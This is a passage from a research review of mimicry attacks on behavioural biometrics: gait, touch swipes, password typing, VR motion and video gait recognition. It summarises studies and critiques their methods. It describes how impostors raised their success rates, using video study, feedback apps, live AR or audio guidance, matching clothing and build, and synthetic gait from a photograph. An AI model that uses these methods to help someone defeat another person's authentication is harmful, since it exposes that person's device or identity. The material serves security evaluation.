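No independent group appears to have repeated the treadmill or the dictionary experiment since 2024. *GaitSpoofNet*, a paper on detecting attacks against video-based gait recognition, lists both treadmill studies and the single-cycle attack in its overview of wearable sensors but mentions no replication of them. Rajesh Kumar and a small circle of co-authors wrote all the treadmill and dictionary papers, and the early evidence that gait resists imitation also came from a single group, in Norway. The two sets of findings conflict, and outside researchers have not thoroughly checked either.

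Newer systems still start from the older view that gait is difficult to imitate. *SyncGait* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeats this view and reports a success rate below 1% for imitators. Its system identifies a customer who walks towards a delivery drone with a phone in hand. It compares the phone's sensor readings with the drone's video of the person's arm swing, and separately checks whether the gait is the customer's. Because an imitator has to pass both tests, the result is weak evidence of how well a phone that relies on gait alone would resist imitation.

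*SyncGait* leaves robots out of its tests because a humanoid robot takes about 1.7 seconds to respond and can cost nearly $15,000. The delay matters when an attacker has to copy someone's movements live. It does not protect a phone that compares a walk with a pattern stored weeks earlier, so it would not justify leaving robots out of tests on such a phone.

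## Testing with people who imitate touch gestures and typing

Some phone systems check the user in the background by how they swipe through pages and photos. For several years, the belief that swipes resist imitation was based on argument rather than testing. In *Touchalytics*, Frank, Biedert and colleagues (2012) described a system that computes 30 features from each stroke. They accepted that an onlooker might copy where a finger goes, but could "hardly imagine" anyone learning its pressure or acceleration by looking over the owner's shoulder. Malware on the phone could record those features, and an attacker who used it might well succeed, but they argued that such an attacker has already defeated the phone's security.

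Bo, Zhang and Li (2013), in *SilentSense*, also measured how much the phone shakes and turns when someone touches it. They argued that these patterns are hard to imitate because they are often invisible. The guests in their experiment used the owners' phones normally and did not try to imitate the owners, so the study did not test this claim, although its introduction presents it as a finding.

### Thirty-two attackers, with video or with recorded swipes

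In *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes*, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2016) tested the argument on both systems and on a third, called LXG after its designers' initials. They collected about 35,000 swipes from 55 people who read Wikipedia articles and looked for differences between pictures. Each system used eight swipes per decision, with its threshold set to give an FRR of 20%.

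They then paid 32 people to act as attackers, with a bonus for each success. Each attacker had eight victims. For four of them, the attacker could watch short video clips of the victim swiping as often as they liked. The clips showed the swipes from above and from the side. For the other four, the attacker practised with an app that compared their swipes with the victim's recorded ones and suggested one correction at a time. This gave 128 attacker-victim pairs per method. In each pair, the attacker made one attack with upward swipes and one with leftward swipes, for a total of 256 attacks per method. During each attack, the attacker also had to search a text or a set of pictures for something, as a snooper would.

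| System | Strangers accepted (FAR) | Attacks that succeeded after video | Attacks that succeeded after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchalytics | 0.4% | 75% | 81% |
| LXG | 4% | 78% | 82% |
| SilentSense | 0.2% | 92% | 91% |
| All attacks | – | 84% | 86% |

As with the treadmill attack on gait, the system that was best at rejecting strangers was the easiest to imitate. The bottom row gives SilentSense as much weight as the other two systems combined, because SilentSense protected half of each attacker's victims. For a system like Touchalytics, the Touchalytics row is a better guide than the bottom row.

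Of the successful attackers who used video, 40% had watched it for less than a minute and 90% for less than two minutes.

### What the 84% counts

An attack counted as successful once the system accepted one set of eight swipes. After a rejection, the attacker could watch the video or practise again, then retry. The 84% is therefore the share of attacks that succeeded with retries allowed, while the FAR is the share of single impostor attempts that the system accepted. Khan and colleagues compare the two directly and report increases in the FAR of up to 45,000%, which exaggerates the difference.

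The paper gives enough detail for a fairer comparison. About 73% of the successful attackers who used video needed only one attempt, so about 61% of all attacks using video succeeded on the first attempt. After practice, 73% of attacks did. The attackers who used video made 3,656 swipes, enough for about 457 decisions. If they all stopped as soon as they got in, the systems accepted them in roughly 47% of decisions. That is more than ten times the highest FAR in the table, so retries explain only a small part of the result.

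A stricter threshold doesn't help much either. When Khan and colleagues reran the recorded attacks at an FRR of 35%, the success rate fell from 84% to 77% for video and from 86% to 83% for practice. At that setting, the phone would wrongly reject its owner in more than a third of decisions. Even the original FRR of 20% is higher than most owners would tolerate, and it would probably be higher still on a later day, because each victim supplied all their data in one visit.

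This experiment is much stronger than the gait studies in one respect, because its baseline is so low that natural resemblance can't account for the result. But only nine people were filmed, which is a weakness because the 128 pairs in the video condition include at most nine different victims. Khan and colleagues found no significant differences between victims or between attackers, but such differences would be hard to detect when most attacks succeed.

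The attackers also imitated one swipe direction at a time and had to pass only once. A system that keeps checking would give them more chances to fail, but imitating one direction could still be enough to read most of an inbox, which takes only upward swipes.

### How much the attacker has to know

In the main experiment, the attackers were told which features the system used, at least those that are easy to explain. Ten other people watched the videos and attacked without this briefing. They knew only that the system measured touch and how the user held the phone. They succeeded in 60% of attacks on Touchalytics, 50% on LXG and 80% on SilentSense. The plain average is 63%, but the paper's introduction gives about 70%, which fits only if SilentSense again counts double.

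Those who failed then heard about the features, watched the videos again and retried, which raised the rates to 75%, 80% and 85%. Some of that gain may come from the second viewing and the extra attempts. A comparison group that retried without hearing about the features would have shown how much of the gain came from that information.

Khan and colleagues also report 76% success when the attacker had practised against one system and the victim's phone used another. The researchers got this figure by taking swipes from attacks that had succeeded against one system and replaying them to the other two, without anyone attempting the attack live. The 76% therefore appears to be a share of successful attacks only, in which case about 65% of all the attacks would have worked against the other system. That is still high enough that a developer gains little by keeping the choice of system secret.

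In another small test, ten attackers watched a victim's video, took notes and came back a week later. They still succeeded in 80% to 90% of attacks. Most had drawn the position and curve of the swipe, and many had noted its speed only as slow, medium or fast. Their success with such rough notes suggests that an attacker doesn't have to match all 31 features that Khan and colleagues computed for Touchalytics.

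### Why hidden features gave so little protection

Frank and colleagues were partly right, since acceleration, speed and curvature were among the hardest features to copy from a video. But they wrongly assumed that being unable to see a feature would make an attacker fail.

A classifier combines all the features of a swipe, so one that starts in the right place, covers the right distance and takes the right time may be accepted even if its acceleration is wrong. Visible features also limit the hidden ones. An imitated swipe with the same length and duration as the user's has the same average speed, even if the attacker never tried to match it.

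An attacker also does not have to learn a hidden feature if most people have nearly the same value for it. Pressure, one of the main examples in the original argument, was among the easier features to match. The attackers' ordinary swipes already made the phone shake and turn about as much as the victims' did. Khan and colleagues review an earlier experiment that also supports the use of typical values, in which a robot swiped with values typical of the general population and raised the EER from 5% to 50%. The robot failed against up to 40% of victims, whose swipes were more unusual.

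The argument about malware was also too narrow, because a friend or colleague can get the victim's swipes by asking them to read an article or look at photos on the attacker's own phone. The attacker then has the pressure and acceleration data without having touched the victim's phone. Practising with this data raised the overall success rate by only two percentage points, which was not significant. It did significantly reduce the number of rejected decisions for Touchalytics and LXG, so practice made attackers more reliable.

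### Typing with and without live guidance

Password typing is harder to imitate than swiping. In *Augmented Reality-based Mimicry Attacks on Behaviour-Based Smartphone Authentication* (2018), Khan, Hengartner and Vogel attacked a system designed to stop a thief who has learned the password, by checking how it is typed. The system computes 24 features for each pair of successive keys, including the timing, the pressure and where the finger lands. It accepts the password if at least 60% of the pairs look like the owner's.

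Eighteen people served as victims and typed three passwords. For "monkey", the FAR against strangers was 3% and the FRR was 22%; for "password", they were 0.4% and 8%; and for "Igur39", 0.2% and 5%. The attackers knew far more than an ordinary thief, because they had the password and recordings of the victim's typing, and saw during practice whether the system would accept them.

Ten attackers practised until they had matched the victim six times in a row. They then put the phone down for 30 seconds and tried to match the victim again from memory. In another experiment, 30 attackers practised the same way but also had guidance during the attack. They either watched the victim's keyboard through their own phone, which showed them where and when to tap, or followed marks on the screen and a series of beeps. In both experiments, the attackers had to imitate the victim twice in a row.

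| | Practice only | Practice and live guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 |
| Attacks | 30 | 360 |
| Completed practice | 80% | 90% |
| Succeeded at the first attempt | 7% | 73% |
| Succeeded within three attempts | 57% | 87% |

In the table, people who never completed practice count as failures. Khan and colleagues also report a 97% success rate for guided attacks, which excludes those people.

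The two groups are not perfectly comparable. Eight of the guided attackers had taken part in the first experiment, and each guided attacker made 12 attacks instead of three, which gave them more chances to improve. But these differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 7% to 73%. At the first attempt, the beeps and marks worked slightly better than the more sophisticated phone display, probably because the display made people type while looking at a small image of the keyboard.

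The unguided attackers learned the right movements in practice but could not retain them. The interval between keys differed by an average of 15 milliseconds between their last two successful practice attempts, and by 24 milliseconds between the last successful practice attempt and a failed first attack. Their position and how long they held each key also drifted. Pressure, which was supposed to be impossible to learn, did not.

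Many of the 24 features are also correlated, so Khan and colleagues could train people on only six. A long list of features can therefore make a system look harder to imitate than it is.

Attackers differed more in typing than in swiping. The faster typists succeeded in 93% to 96% of attacks, depending on the password, and the slower ones in 82% to 86%. Thirteen attackers accepted an offer to try again with victims they had failed to imitate and succeeded in seven of 19 attacks. Every victim was successfully imitated by at least one attacker.

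Khan and colleagues describe an older experiment with computer keyboards in which 84 people learned to imitate two features of the victim's typing. The best 14 reached a success rate of 99%. This figure shows what an attacker could achieve by recruiting talented imitators, not what a typical person can do.

In a 2020 journal article on the phone-typing attacks, the same group extended live guidance to a system that recognises swipes.

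### BioMoTouch and the shape of the finger

The results for BioMoTouch look like the opposite of those for swipes. The system checks a single press of the thumb, and it combines the movement of the phone with the touchscreen's electrical image of the finger. Ling and colleagues tested it on the same model of phone that the 2016 experiment used and against three kinds of attack, each with 800 attempts:

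| Attack | What happened | Accepted by BioMoTouch | Accepted by a commercial fingerprint reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Eight attackers watched one victim each, then made 100 presses with their own finger | 0.51% | not applicable |
| Artificial finger | Replicas of eight people's fingers pressed the screen | 0.90% | 15.73% |
| Coerced use | An attacker moved the victim's limp finger, as if the victim were asleep | 0.51% | 100% |

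In coerced use, which the paper calls a puppet attack, the finger is the victim's but somebody else controls its movement. The test does not cover victims who press the screen themselves under threat, and their movements might be close to normal.

The imitators were less well informed than those of 2016. The paper's threat model includes an attacker who studies video and keeps adjusting, but the only imitators it reports testing watched the victim and copied where and how the victim pressed. It mentions no practice on the victim's recorded data and no feedback on the attempts. The fair comparison is therefore with the 2016 attackers who used video, though even they were briefed on the features and learned when the system had rejected them.

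They nevertheless got in about half the time per decision, while the BioMoTouch imitators got in about once in 200 presses. The most obvious explanation for the difference is the shape of the finger. An attacker can change the speed of a swipe but not the shape of their own thumb, and watching someone press a fixed spot reveals little to copy. This is plausible but untested. Ling and colleagues built one version that used only the phone's motion and another that used only the touchscreen, with EERs of about 1% each, but they did not report how well either resisted the imitators. If the motion-only version also kept them out, the shape of the finger could not be the reason.

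The 0.51% is also an average over only eight pairs, or about four accepted presses. If all four came from one pair, that victim's risk would be 4% per press. Even if one in four people could learn to copy a press reliably, there would be about a 10% chance that eight randomly chosen imitators would all fail. Ling and colleagues do not give the FRR at the threshold they used for the attacks. When they followed eight people for five weeks, the EER rose from 0.27% to about 1%, so a threshold that works on the first day may later reject too many owners. The result is encouraging for a system that measures the finger as well as its movement, but it does not show that the system would withstand someone who practises with the victim's data.

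### Why swipes were easier to copy than walks

People who watched a swipe for a minute or two usually passed authentication, while most of Mjaaland's imitators could not copy a walk reliably after hours of coaching. No experiment has asked the same people to imitate both, so any explanation of the difference has to rely on separate studies with different systems and thresholds. The contrast is also less clear because Abdrabou and colleagues concluded from their phone experiment that people can imitate another person's walk.

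One likely reason is that a swipe involves fewer parts of the body, mainly a finger and a steady hand. Changing one part of a walk tends to disturb the others, as Mjaaland's imitators found. A person can also stop and think between swipes, but not between steps. Both points are conjecture, since nobody has measured the effect of varying the number of moving parts or the pauses.

There is better evidence that visible targets help imitators. A swipe starts and ends at points on a screen, so an imitator can see whether their finger is in the right place. In the 2016 study, attackers matched positions better when the practice app had drawn the victim's swipe for them. In the typing study, showing people where and when to tap made a first attempt about ten times as likely to succeed. Because people were shown both position and timing, that result doesn't establish how much seeing the target helped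 on its own. Neither experiment included walking.

The evidence does not support quick feedback as the main reason, although it is often a good way to learn a movement and eight swipes take only seconds. The attackers who used video had no feedback on individual swipes and did almost as well as those who practised with feedback. The unguided typists had plenty of feedback during practice and still nearly always failed at the first attempt. Feedback may be more useful for walking, where an imitator can't see the acceleration of a phone in their own pocket.

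Khan and colleagues suggest another explanation when they discuss phones that owners unlock by drawing a gesture of their own. Earlier tests had found that such gestures resisted people who watched them, and Khan and colleagues suspect this is because owners repeat a chosen gesture more consistently than an ordinary swipe. If an owner's swipes vary widely, the system has to accept a wide range of movements, and an imitator only has to match one of them. This is also conjecture, but a tester could check whether imitators succeed more often against victims whose own movements vary more.

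## Testing with people who imitate movements in virtual reality

A person wearing a virtual-reality headset makes large movements and usually can't see who is watching. *BioMove* (Olade, Fleming and Liang, 2020) gives both as reasons why onlookers can steal a PIN or swipe pattern more easily in virtual reality than on a phone. The same conditions should also help someone copy the movements themselves. Few researchers have asked people to try, though, and the most informative test so far had only two victims and four imitators.

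### Three tasks and eight pairs

Jeon and colleagues recruited six of the 24 people from their baseline study for an imitation test. The victims were a man between 170 and 180 cm tall and a woman between 150 and 160 cm tall. Two other men and two other women each attacked both victims, making eight attacker-victim pairs. The test imagines an attacker who is a guest or relative, knows that the headset checks movements, and puts it on while the owner is out of the room.

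The attackers went through three stages. At first they knew only the victim's height. They then watched the victim do each task four times at close range. Finally, they spent 30 to 60 minutes studying videos of the victim filmed from the front, side and back. At each stage they made ten attempts per task against each victim, so every percentage in the first three rows of the table is a share of 80 attempts.

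| Task | Knowing only the height | After live observation | After video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | 3.8% (3) | 16.3% (13) | 23.8% (19) |
| Pointing | 1.3% (1) | 0% (0) | 1.3% (1) |
| Typing | 0% (0) | 1.3% (1) | 0% (0) |
| All tasks (240 attempts) | 1.7% (4) | 5.8% (14) | 8.3% (20) |

The paper's results section and chart place the single typing success after live observation, but its discussion places it after video. The results section is right, because the totals of 14 successes after live observation and 20 after video add up only if the typing success is counted under live observation.

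Grabbing was by far the easiest task to imitate, although its baseline EER was among the lowest and well below pointing's. A designer choosing between the two by EER would have picked the one that imitators could copy. The treadmill attack on gait and the imitation of swipes also reversed the ranking by EER.

Grabbing may have been easier to imitate than pointing because an onlooker can see more of the movement. To grab the balls, the wearer moves a hand around a circle 70 cm wide, half a metre in front of the body. To point at a distant ball or key, the wearer can keep the hand almost in place and turn it slightly, and the onlooker cannot see the virtual ray that shows where it is aiming. Jeon and colleagues suggest instead that people grab objects in much the same way, so the model has little to tell them apart by. If so, ordinary strangers should also have got in often, and the low EER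 indicates that they did not.

This explanation is also untested, but it suggests that visible targets, which seemed to help people imitate swipes, are not enough on their own. The imitators could see the balls and keys through the headset in all three tasks, yet they succeeded in only three of 480 attempts at pointing and typing.

Jeon and colleagues recommend typing where security matters most and grabbing only in trusted surroundings. Users may dislike this advice, because 75% of the participants found typing hard or very hard, while 87.5% found grabbing easy or very easy.

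### Separating information from practice

The first stage comes close to a control that most of the gait studies lacked. In it, the same four people attacked the same two victims before seeing anything to copy. Natural resemblance alone therefore cannot explain their later success at grabbing, and something they gained between the stages helped them.

The effect of the videos is less certain because every attacker went through the stages in the same order. By the time they had studied the videos, they had also watched the victim live and made 20 attempts at each task as that victim. The 23.8% success rate therefore reflects video, live observation and practice combined, and any of these could have led to the six additional successes after the videos.

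General familiarity with the headset is unlikely to explain why the attackers improved at grabbing. They had already done all three tasks in the baseline study, where each made 90 recordings of grabbing, and they did not improve at pointing or typing. Practice at copying one particular person could still explain the improvement.

Reversing the order for half the attackers would not solve this, because someone who has studied a video can't go back to knowing only the victim's height. *BeeHIVE* (2022), which tests a system that recognises people by how they handle objects in a smart office, uses separate groups of attackers instead. One of 13 employees was the victim. Six colleagues watched in person and attacked the same day, while the other six could study videos overnight and attacked the next day.

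No attacker in that design carries practice from one condition to the other. But with six people in each group, one gifted imitator could account for a difference between the groups. A tester could also keep the three stages and add a control group that makes the same number of attempts without new information. Any improvement in that group would be due to practice.

More seriously, Jeon and colleagues do not state the threshold for the attacks, or how often the system rejected the two victims at that threshold. Readers therefore can't compare the 3.8% with an ordinary FAR. The omission also weakens the comparison between tasks. If the pointing model used a stricter threshold than the grabbing model, that alone would have kept out more imitators. The difference of 19 successes to one is probably too large for thresholds alone to explain, but the paper includes no figures that would rule this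 out.

### The advantage of similar height

Most of the successful attacks after live observation came from attackers of about the victim's height. The design was well suited to testing this because each attacker had one victim of similar height and one of different height, which keeps the effects of talent and sex separate from that of height. Two of the attackers, a man and a woman, were within 5 cm of one victim's height and at least 10 cm from the other's, and the other two attackers had the reverse pairing.

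Jeon and colleagues do not publish the success rate for each pair. If all 19 successful grabs after video came from the four pairs of similar height, those pairs would have succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts, or 48%, and the other pairs in none. The overall rate of 23.8% would then understate the risk from an attacker of similar build, such as a sibling, and overstate the risk from a much taller stranger.

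An attacker's height probably matters, because 15 of the system's 221 features are statistics on how high the headset and the two controllers are above the floor. An attacker of the wrong height starts with the wrong values for these features, however good the imitation. Jeon and colleagues gave attackers who were shorter than their victim a footstool of 6 to 10 cm, which corrects for height but not for arm length. They made no height correction for attackers who were taller. A tester should report the two groups separately, because a real attacker could also stand on something to match a taller victim.

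This may be a real difference from gait authentication on phones, where Kumar and colleagues found no clear advantage for imitators who resembled their victims. Unlike a phone in a pocket, a headset constantly measures its wearer's height.

### Two earlier tests

At least two experiments tested virtual-reality authentication with real attackers before the one by Jeon and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first. In 2020, Olade and colleagues tested a system that tracks the head, eyes and hands while the wearer moves balls and cubes into containers. They filmed one man and one woman with three cameras and showed the videos to 12 attackers. Six attackers were similar to the victims in height, arm span and weight, and six were chosen at random. Each attacker then did all the tasks five times.

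The system gives its decision as a confidence value, which averaged 0.98 for genuine users. No attacker reached 0.5. Attackers whose build was similar to the victim's came closer than the others, and closer still if they were also the same sex, which agrees with the later result on height.

Olade and colleagues conclude that a threshold above 0.8 would be sufficient. They chose this figure after seeing the attackers' results, so it was bound to keep these attackers out. They do not report how often it would reject the owners. Their separate rule for rejecting people who are not enrolled has an FRR of 1.3%, but they tested it only on other participants' ordinary movements. The results from the 12 attackers are good evidence that copying this system's users from video is difficult, but they do not support a specific threshold.

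Their result is hard to compare with the 23.8% for grabbing, even though both tasks involve picking up virtual objects. The earlier system also tracked eye movements, its tasks were more varied, and neither paper reports error rates for owners and attackers at a common threshold. Any of these could explain the difference.

The oldest of the three tests covers only eye movements. *Continuous Authentication Using Eye Movement Response of Implicit Visual Stimuli* (2018) describes a prototype headset that films the wearer's eyes while ordinary apps are running. With 30 people, the EER was 6.9% on the same day and 9.7% two weeks later. When attackers tried to imitate a legitimate user's eye movements, the system accepted 14.17% of attempts with a simple scene and 3.61% with a complex one.

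A complex scene gives viewers more places to look, so an imitator plausibly finds it harder to follow the same gaze path. Such a scene may also make ordinary users easier to tell apart. To separate the two effects, a tester would compare the imitators' rates with those of strangers viewing the same scenes at the same threshold.

The study recommends using complex scenes and limiting attempts. The limit has to be low. If each attempt succeeded independently at a rate of 14.17% with the simple scene and 3.61% with the complex one, an imitator with three tries would get in 37% and 10% of the time, respectively. Successful attacks would take about 7 and 28 attempts on average at those rates, but the reported averages were 5.67 and 13.50. They could be lower because they leave out attackers who never got in, or because some attackers were much better than others. Either way, designers should not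 treat 13.50 as a safe number of tries to allow.

### Writing a word in the air

A user can also authenticate with a movement chosen for the purpose, like a signature. Rack, Schach and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Passwords*, asked 48 people to write words in the air with a headset's hand controller, in two sessions. Their model was trained on recordings of 71 other people playing a game. It converts each movement to a set of numbers, which should be similar for movements by the same person, and measures how similar a new movement is to the stored ones.

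The model works with accelerations relative to the head, so it discards the wearer's height, which Jeon and colleagues' system uses. It also does not check which word someone has written. Strangers who wrote the right word were accepted no more often than strangers who wrote a different one. The word did affect the owner's acceptance rate, which fell by 14 to 24 percentage points at most thresholds when the word was wrong.

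Rack and colleagues fixed four thresholds using strangers and then applied them to imitators, which is the right order.

| Threshold | Strangers accepted (FAR) | Owners rejected (FRR) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1% | 72% |
| Moderate | 1% | 48% |
| Lenient | 10% | 19% |
| Permissive | 25% | 9% |

Rack and colleagues' first imitation test failed. Participants watched videos of a victim and were supposed to copy the writing, but many took far longer than the victim or did not notice the order of the strokes. The researchers decided that real attackers would take more care and left the results out of their main analysis. They were right to distrust the results, because careless imitators make any system look safe. But a tester who discards imitators after the test can also discard inconvenient results, so it is better to set a minimum standard beforehand, such as the correct stroke order and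 roughly the right duration. Paying for each success, as Khan and colleagues did in their swipe experiment, might also help.

For the second attempt, the researchers recruited colleagues and told them what to look for, including speed, stroke order, letter size and hand angle. Two men served as victims and wrote three different words or phrases. The text mentions six attackers, but the chart shows seven, including the two victims, who attacked each other. Each attacker copied each word three times.

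One attacker, labelled A5 in the chart, did much better than the rest. Against the second victim, A5 passed the strict threshold once and passed the moderate threshold at least once with each of the three words. For two of the words, A5's similarity scores were higher than the victim's own. No other attacker passed either threshold, and no attacker reached the first victim's average score.

In their summary, Rack and colleagues report that the model separated owners from informed imitators slightly better than from strangers. The chance that a genuine attempt scores higher than a false one was 95% for the imitators and 93% for the strangers. But the 93% comes from all 48 participants and the 95% from only two victims, who may have written more consistently than most. The average also obscures how well A5 did. At the moderate threshold, which accepts only 1% of strangers' attempts, a headset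 that allowed three tries would have let A5 in as the second victim, whichever word he had chosen.

Two victims are too few to tell whether A5 was unusually talented or the second victim was unusually easy to copy. A5's failure against the first victim suggests that the pairing of attacker and victim mattered. Rack and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn against generalising from it. The thresholds that kept out everyone but A5 would also have rejected the average owner about half the time or more, so a product would probably need a more lenient threshold. Rack and colleagues expect owners to become more consistent with practice, which would allow a stricter threshold, but they have not yet tested this.

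In this test, as in the others based on visible movements, the attackers had video at best, so it does not cover an attacker who has the victim's tracking data.

### Resistance without imitators

Papers on new headset systems often describe them as secure without testing whether anyone can imitate a user. *Sign in the Air to Unlock* (Abdolrahimi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) reports as its main results an EER of 2.5% on an existing collection of air signatures and 76% accuracy at telling 22 headset users apart. The EER does not come from the paper's headset data. The 76% accuracy is far better than guessing, which would be right less than 5% of the time, but it measures recognition among known users. The abstract mentions no attempt to forge a signature made with the headset, so neither figure should be quoted as evidence that the headset system resists imitation.

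Research on handwritten signatures has long tested with forgeries as well as genuine samples. *AirSignatureDB* (2025) includes both for signatures made in the air with a phone. A dataset of movements recorded with VR headsets could likewise include imitations.

Rupp, Grießer and colleagues, in *Authentication in Immersive Virtual Environments through Gesture-Based Interaction with a Virtual Agent*, argue that their system's design makes it resistant to attacks. The user greets one of four virtual figures with a secret sequence of gestures, such as a wave and a fist bump. An onlooker can see the gestures but not which figure they are meant for. Five experts tried the system, but the evaluation covered only speed, errors and ease of use, not attacks.

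The system also checks which gestures someone makes, not how they make them, so it is closer to a PIN than to a motion authenticator. An onlooker who remembers the sequence does not have to move like the victim and has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right figure on the first try. Seeing where the victim stands and looks may improve those odds.

*HT-Auth* (He, Ran and colleagues, 2025) could more easily mislead a reader because it reports a numerical result for an "impersonation attack". The wearer tenses their neck for about a second, and the headset's IMU measures the slight tremor of the head. The paper defines the attacker as someone who watches the victim and tries to reproduce this tremor. For the test, however, the researchers took each of the 20 participants in turn as the victim and used existing recordings of the other 19 as the attacks. Those 19 had tensed their own necks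 as instructed, without trying to copy anyone.

The resulting 1.75% is a second measurement of the FAR against zero-effort impostors. It is close to the 1.41% in the main evaluation because the two tests measure nearly the same thing, but the paper presents the 1.75% as evidence of high resistance to impersonation.

He and colleagues ran two other tests, but neither used people who were trying to produce a tremor. In one, five people who did not know that they needed to produce a tremor turned their heads at random for two minutes, and the system accepted none of their movements. The other was an injection attack, in which software reconstructed the sensor readings from video of a victim and fed them into the system, bypassing the sensor. The system rejected all of these too.

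The case for tremors therefore rests on the argument that they depend on the structure of a person's neck muscles, which nobody can copy by watching. Researchers once made a similar argument about pressure and acceleration in swipes, and it failed when Khan and colleagues tested it with people. The argument may well be right for tremors, and the tremor is a much larger part of the signal here than pressure is in a swipe.

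The chance of accepting a stranger rose from 1.43% with one attempt to 4.31% with three and 6.82% with five, almost exactly as expected if each attempt were independent. Imitators who can see their scores may do better because they can learn from each attempt. A proper test would let them watch the victim, vary how hard and how long they tense their necks, and see how close each attempt came.

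## Testing gait recognition that works from video

Some of Mjaaland's imitators came to look like their victim, and they might have done better against a system that works from video, because a camera records how people look. But they would also have had to match things a belt sensor hardly registers, such as the victim's shoulders, hair and coat.

*RobustGait* (2025) describes gait recognition from video as a two-step process in which errors in the first step affect the second. The software first extracts the walker from each frame, then compares the resulting sequence with stored ones. Most systems reduce the walker to a silhouette, which removes the background and the colour of the clothes but keeps the outline of the body and of everything worn on it. *MHRGait* (2026) points out that a silhouette shows movement only through changes in the outline, which clothing and carried objects also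 affect. Other systems estimate the positions of joints such as knees and elbows and track them over time. The resulting skeleton leaves out clothing, but its proportions still reflect the person's build.

*MMGait* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much clothing affects current systems. It tested 525 people walking normally, with their own backpack, and after changing both upper and lower garments. The table gives the share of walks for which the closest stored walk belonged to the same person. LiDAR is a laser scanner that measures distances to points on the body.

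| Input | Normal walk | With a backpack | After a change of clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 98.5% | 96.4% | 61.0% |
| Skeleton points from video | 84.7% | 71.6% | 51.2% |
| LiDAR points | 97.0% | 94.8% | 76.6% |

Skeleton-based recognition lost about the same share of its accuracy as silhouette-based recognition, possibly because loose clothes make joints harder to locate. These figures show how often a system fails to recognize people who change their clothes, not how often it would accept someone else wearing the victim's clothes. The main tests of the latter are more than ten years old.

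### Twenty-two people in white overalls

The University of Southampton's *Gait biometrics still walking the walk* (2011) describes a television demonstration of the university's gait system. Mark Nixon and two doctoral students swapped clothes and put on hats, scarves and a motorcycle helmet, but failed to fool it. Nixon and one of the students then co-wrote *Can gait biometrics be spoofed?* (Hadid, Bustard and Nixon, 2012), the first study of clothing imitation against video gait recognition, which showed that such imitation could work.

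*Gait Anti-spoofing* (Bustard, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of these experiments, which tested two systems. One, from the University of Oulu, used two-dimensional silhouettes and described their shape and how they changed over time. The other, from Southampton, combined footage from eight cameras into a three-dimensional model, calculated a side view and averaged the silhouettes over a gait cycle. For the baseline, 113 people walked through a tunnel of cameras nine times, on the same day and in the same clothes. The EER was about 4% for the Oulu system and 6% for Southampton's.

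For the attacks, 22 people aged 20 to 55 walked through the tunnel in their normal clothes and again with white overalls on top. The researchers then compared each person's walks in overalls with everyone else's walks in overalls. The EER rose to 28% for the Oulu system and 12% for Southampton's. Bustard and colleagues call this "a small advantage", which understates a sevenfold increase.

The 28% also understates the risk, because a system in use would keep its original threshold. At roughly that threshold, the Oulu system accepted about 40% of attempts in matching clothes. *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks* (Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2013) gives 60% for the same kind of attack at an FRR of 10%. That threshold is stricter, so the rate should have been lower than 40%. The 2014 account describes a revised protocol that set aside half of the 22 people for training, which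 may explain the discrepancy. Both numbers are best treated as rough.

In another attack, each person targeted whoever had the most similar build, as measured by gait silhouette. This assumes that the attacker knows the system completely and can film possible victims. Bustard and colleagues call the result an upper bound for a pool of 22 people. At an FRR of 5%, the Southampton system accepted about 20% of these attempts, compared with about 5% of strangers in the baseline. When the attackers also wore matching overalls, the FAR at the baseline EER threshold rose from about 5% to between 60% and 95%.

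Choosing the victim in this way is the video version of the closest-person attack that Gafurov and Snekkenes described for hip sensors.

The experiments have several weaknesses:

- The victims' stored walks were also recorded in overalls. This is realistic for a hospital or laboratory where everyone wears a uniform, but it doesn't show what happens when someone buys a coat like the victim's.
- The baseline came from a different set of recordings. Without a comparison of the same 22 people in normal clothes against all the others, some of the increase could be due to the change of people.
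- Nobody tried to copy anyone's walk, so the results cover only appearance and natural resemblance.

The television demonstration could prove little by comparison, since three people form only six attacker-victim pairs.

These attacks leave nothing artificial to detect, since a real person in real clothes walks past the camera. The researchers therefore changed what the systems compared. The Oulu group divided the body into ten horizontal strips to keep altered parts of the outline separate from the rest. This cut the acceptance rate for attackers in matching clothes from 40% to 15%, but slightly increased errors in ordinary use. The Southampton group added silhouettes from the front and from above, which cut the rate for attackers of similar build from 20% to 2.5%.

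The series ended with a journal article, *Gait biometrics under spoofing attacks* (2015), by Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues. Neural networks have since replaced both systems, and the old error rates can't be carried over to them. The test design is still usable, and the losses that Wang and colleagues measured after a change of clothes are a good reason to repeat it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) still described such attacks, made in front of the camera, as relatively unexplored.

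### A fake walk from one photograph

In much of the later research, software generates the walk. *Attacking Gait Recognition Systems via Silhouette Guided GANs* (2019), for example, proposes intercepting a camera's video stream and replacing it with synthetic video, which is an injection attack.

Hirose, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Consideration on Gait Spoofing*, assume an attacker with a single photograph of the victim and a database of silhouettes of unrelated people. The attacker has a good guess at how the recognition system summarises a walk but does not otherwise know its design. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a fake video of a politician in a compromising place, rather than trying to unlock anything, and a member of the public checks the video with gait recognition software.

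Their software estimates the victim's body shape from the photograph and generates silhouettes for a complete walk. The estimate is incomplete because one photograph may not show the arms, for example. To improve it, Hirose and colleagues use a "master gait", a pattern that the verification systems of two or more people would accept. They adjust the estimated shape to emphasise its resemblance to a few people in the attacker's database, until it becomes a master gait for those people.

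A recognition system that had to choose among 34 people matched the fake walks to the intended victim 69% of the time without the master-gait step and 78% of the time with it. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. When the step used the resemblance to too many people, the results were worse than without the step.

The 69% may be the more important figure. A photograph contains no movement, so the system seems to have identified most people largely by their shape. That would help an attacker who resembles the victim, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an attacker can copy someone's walk.

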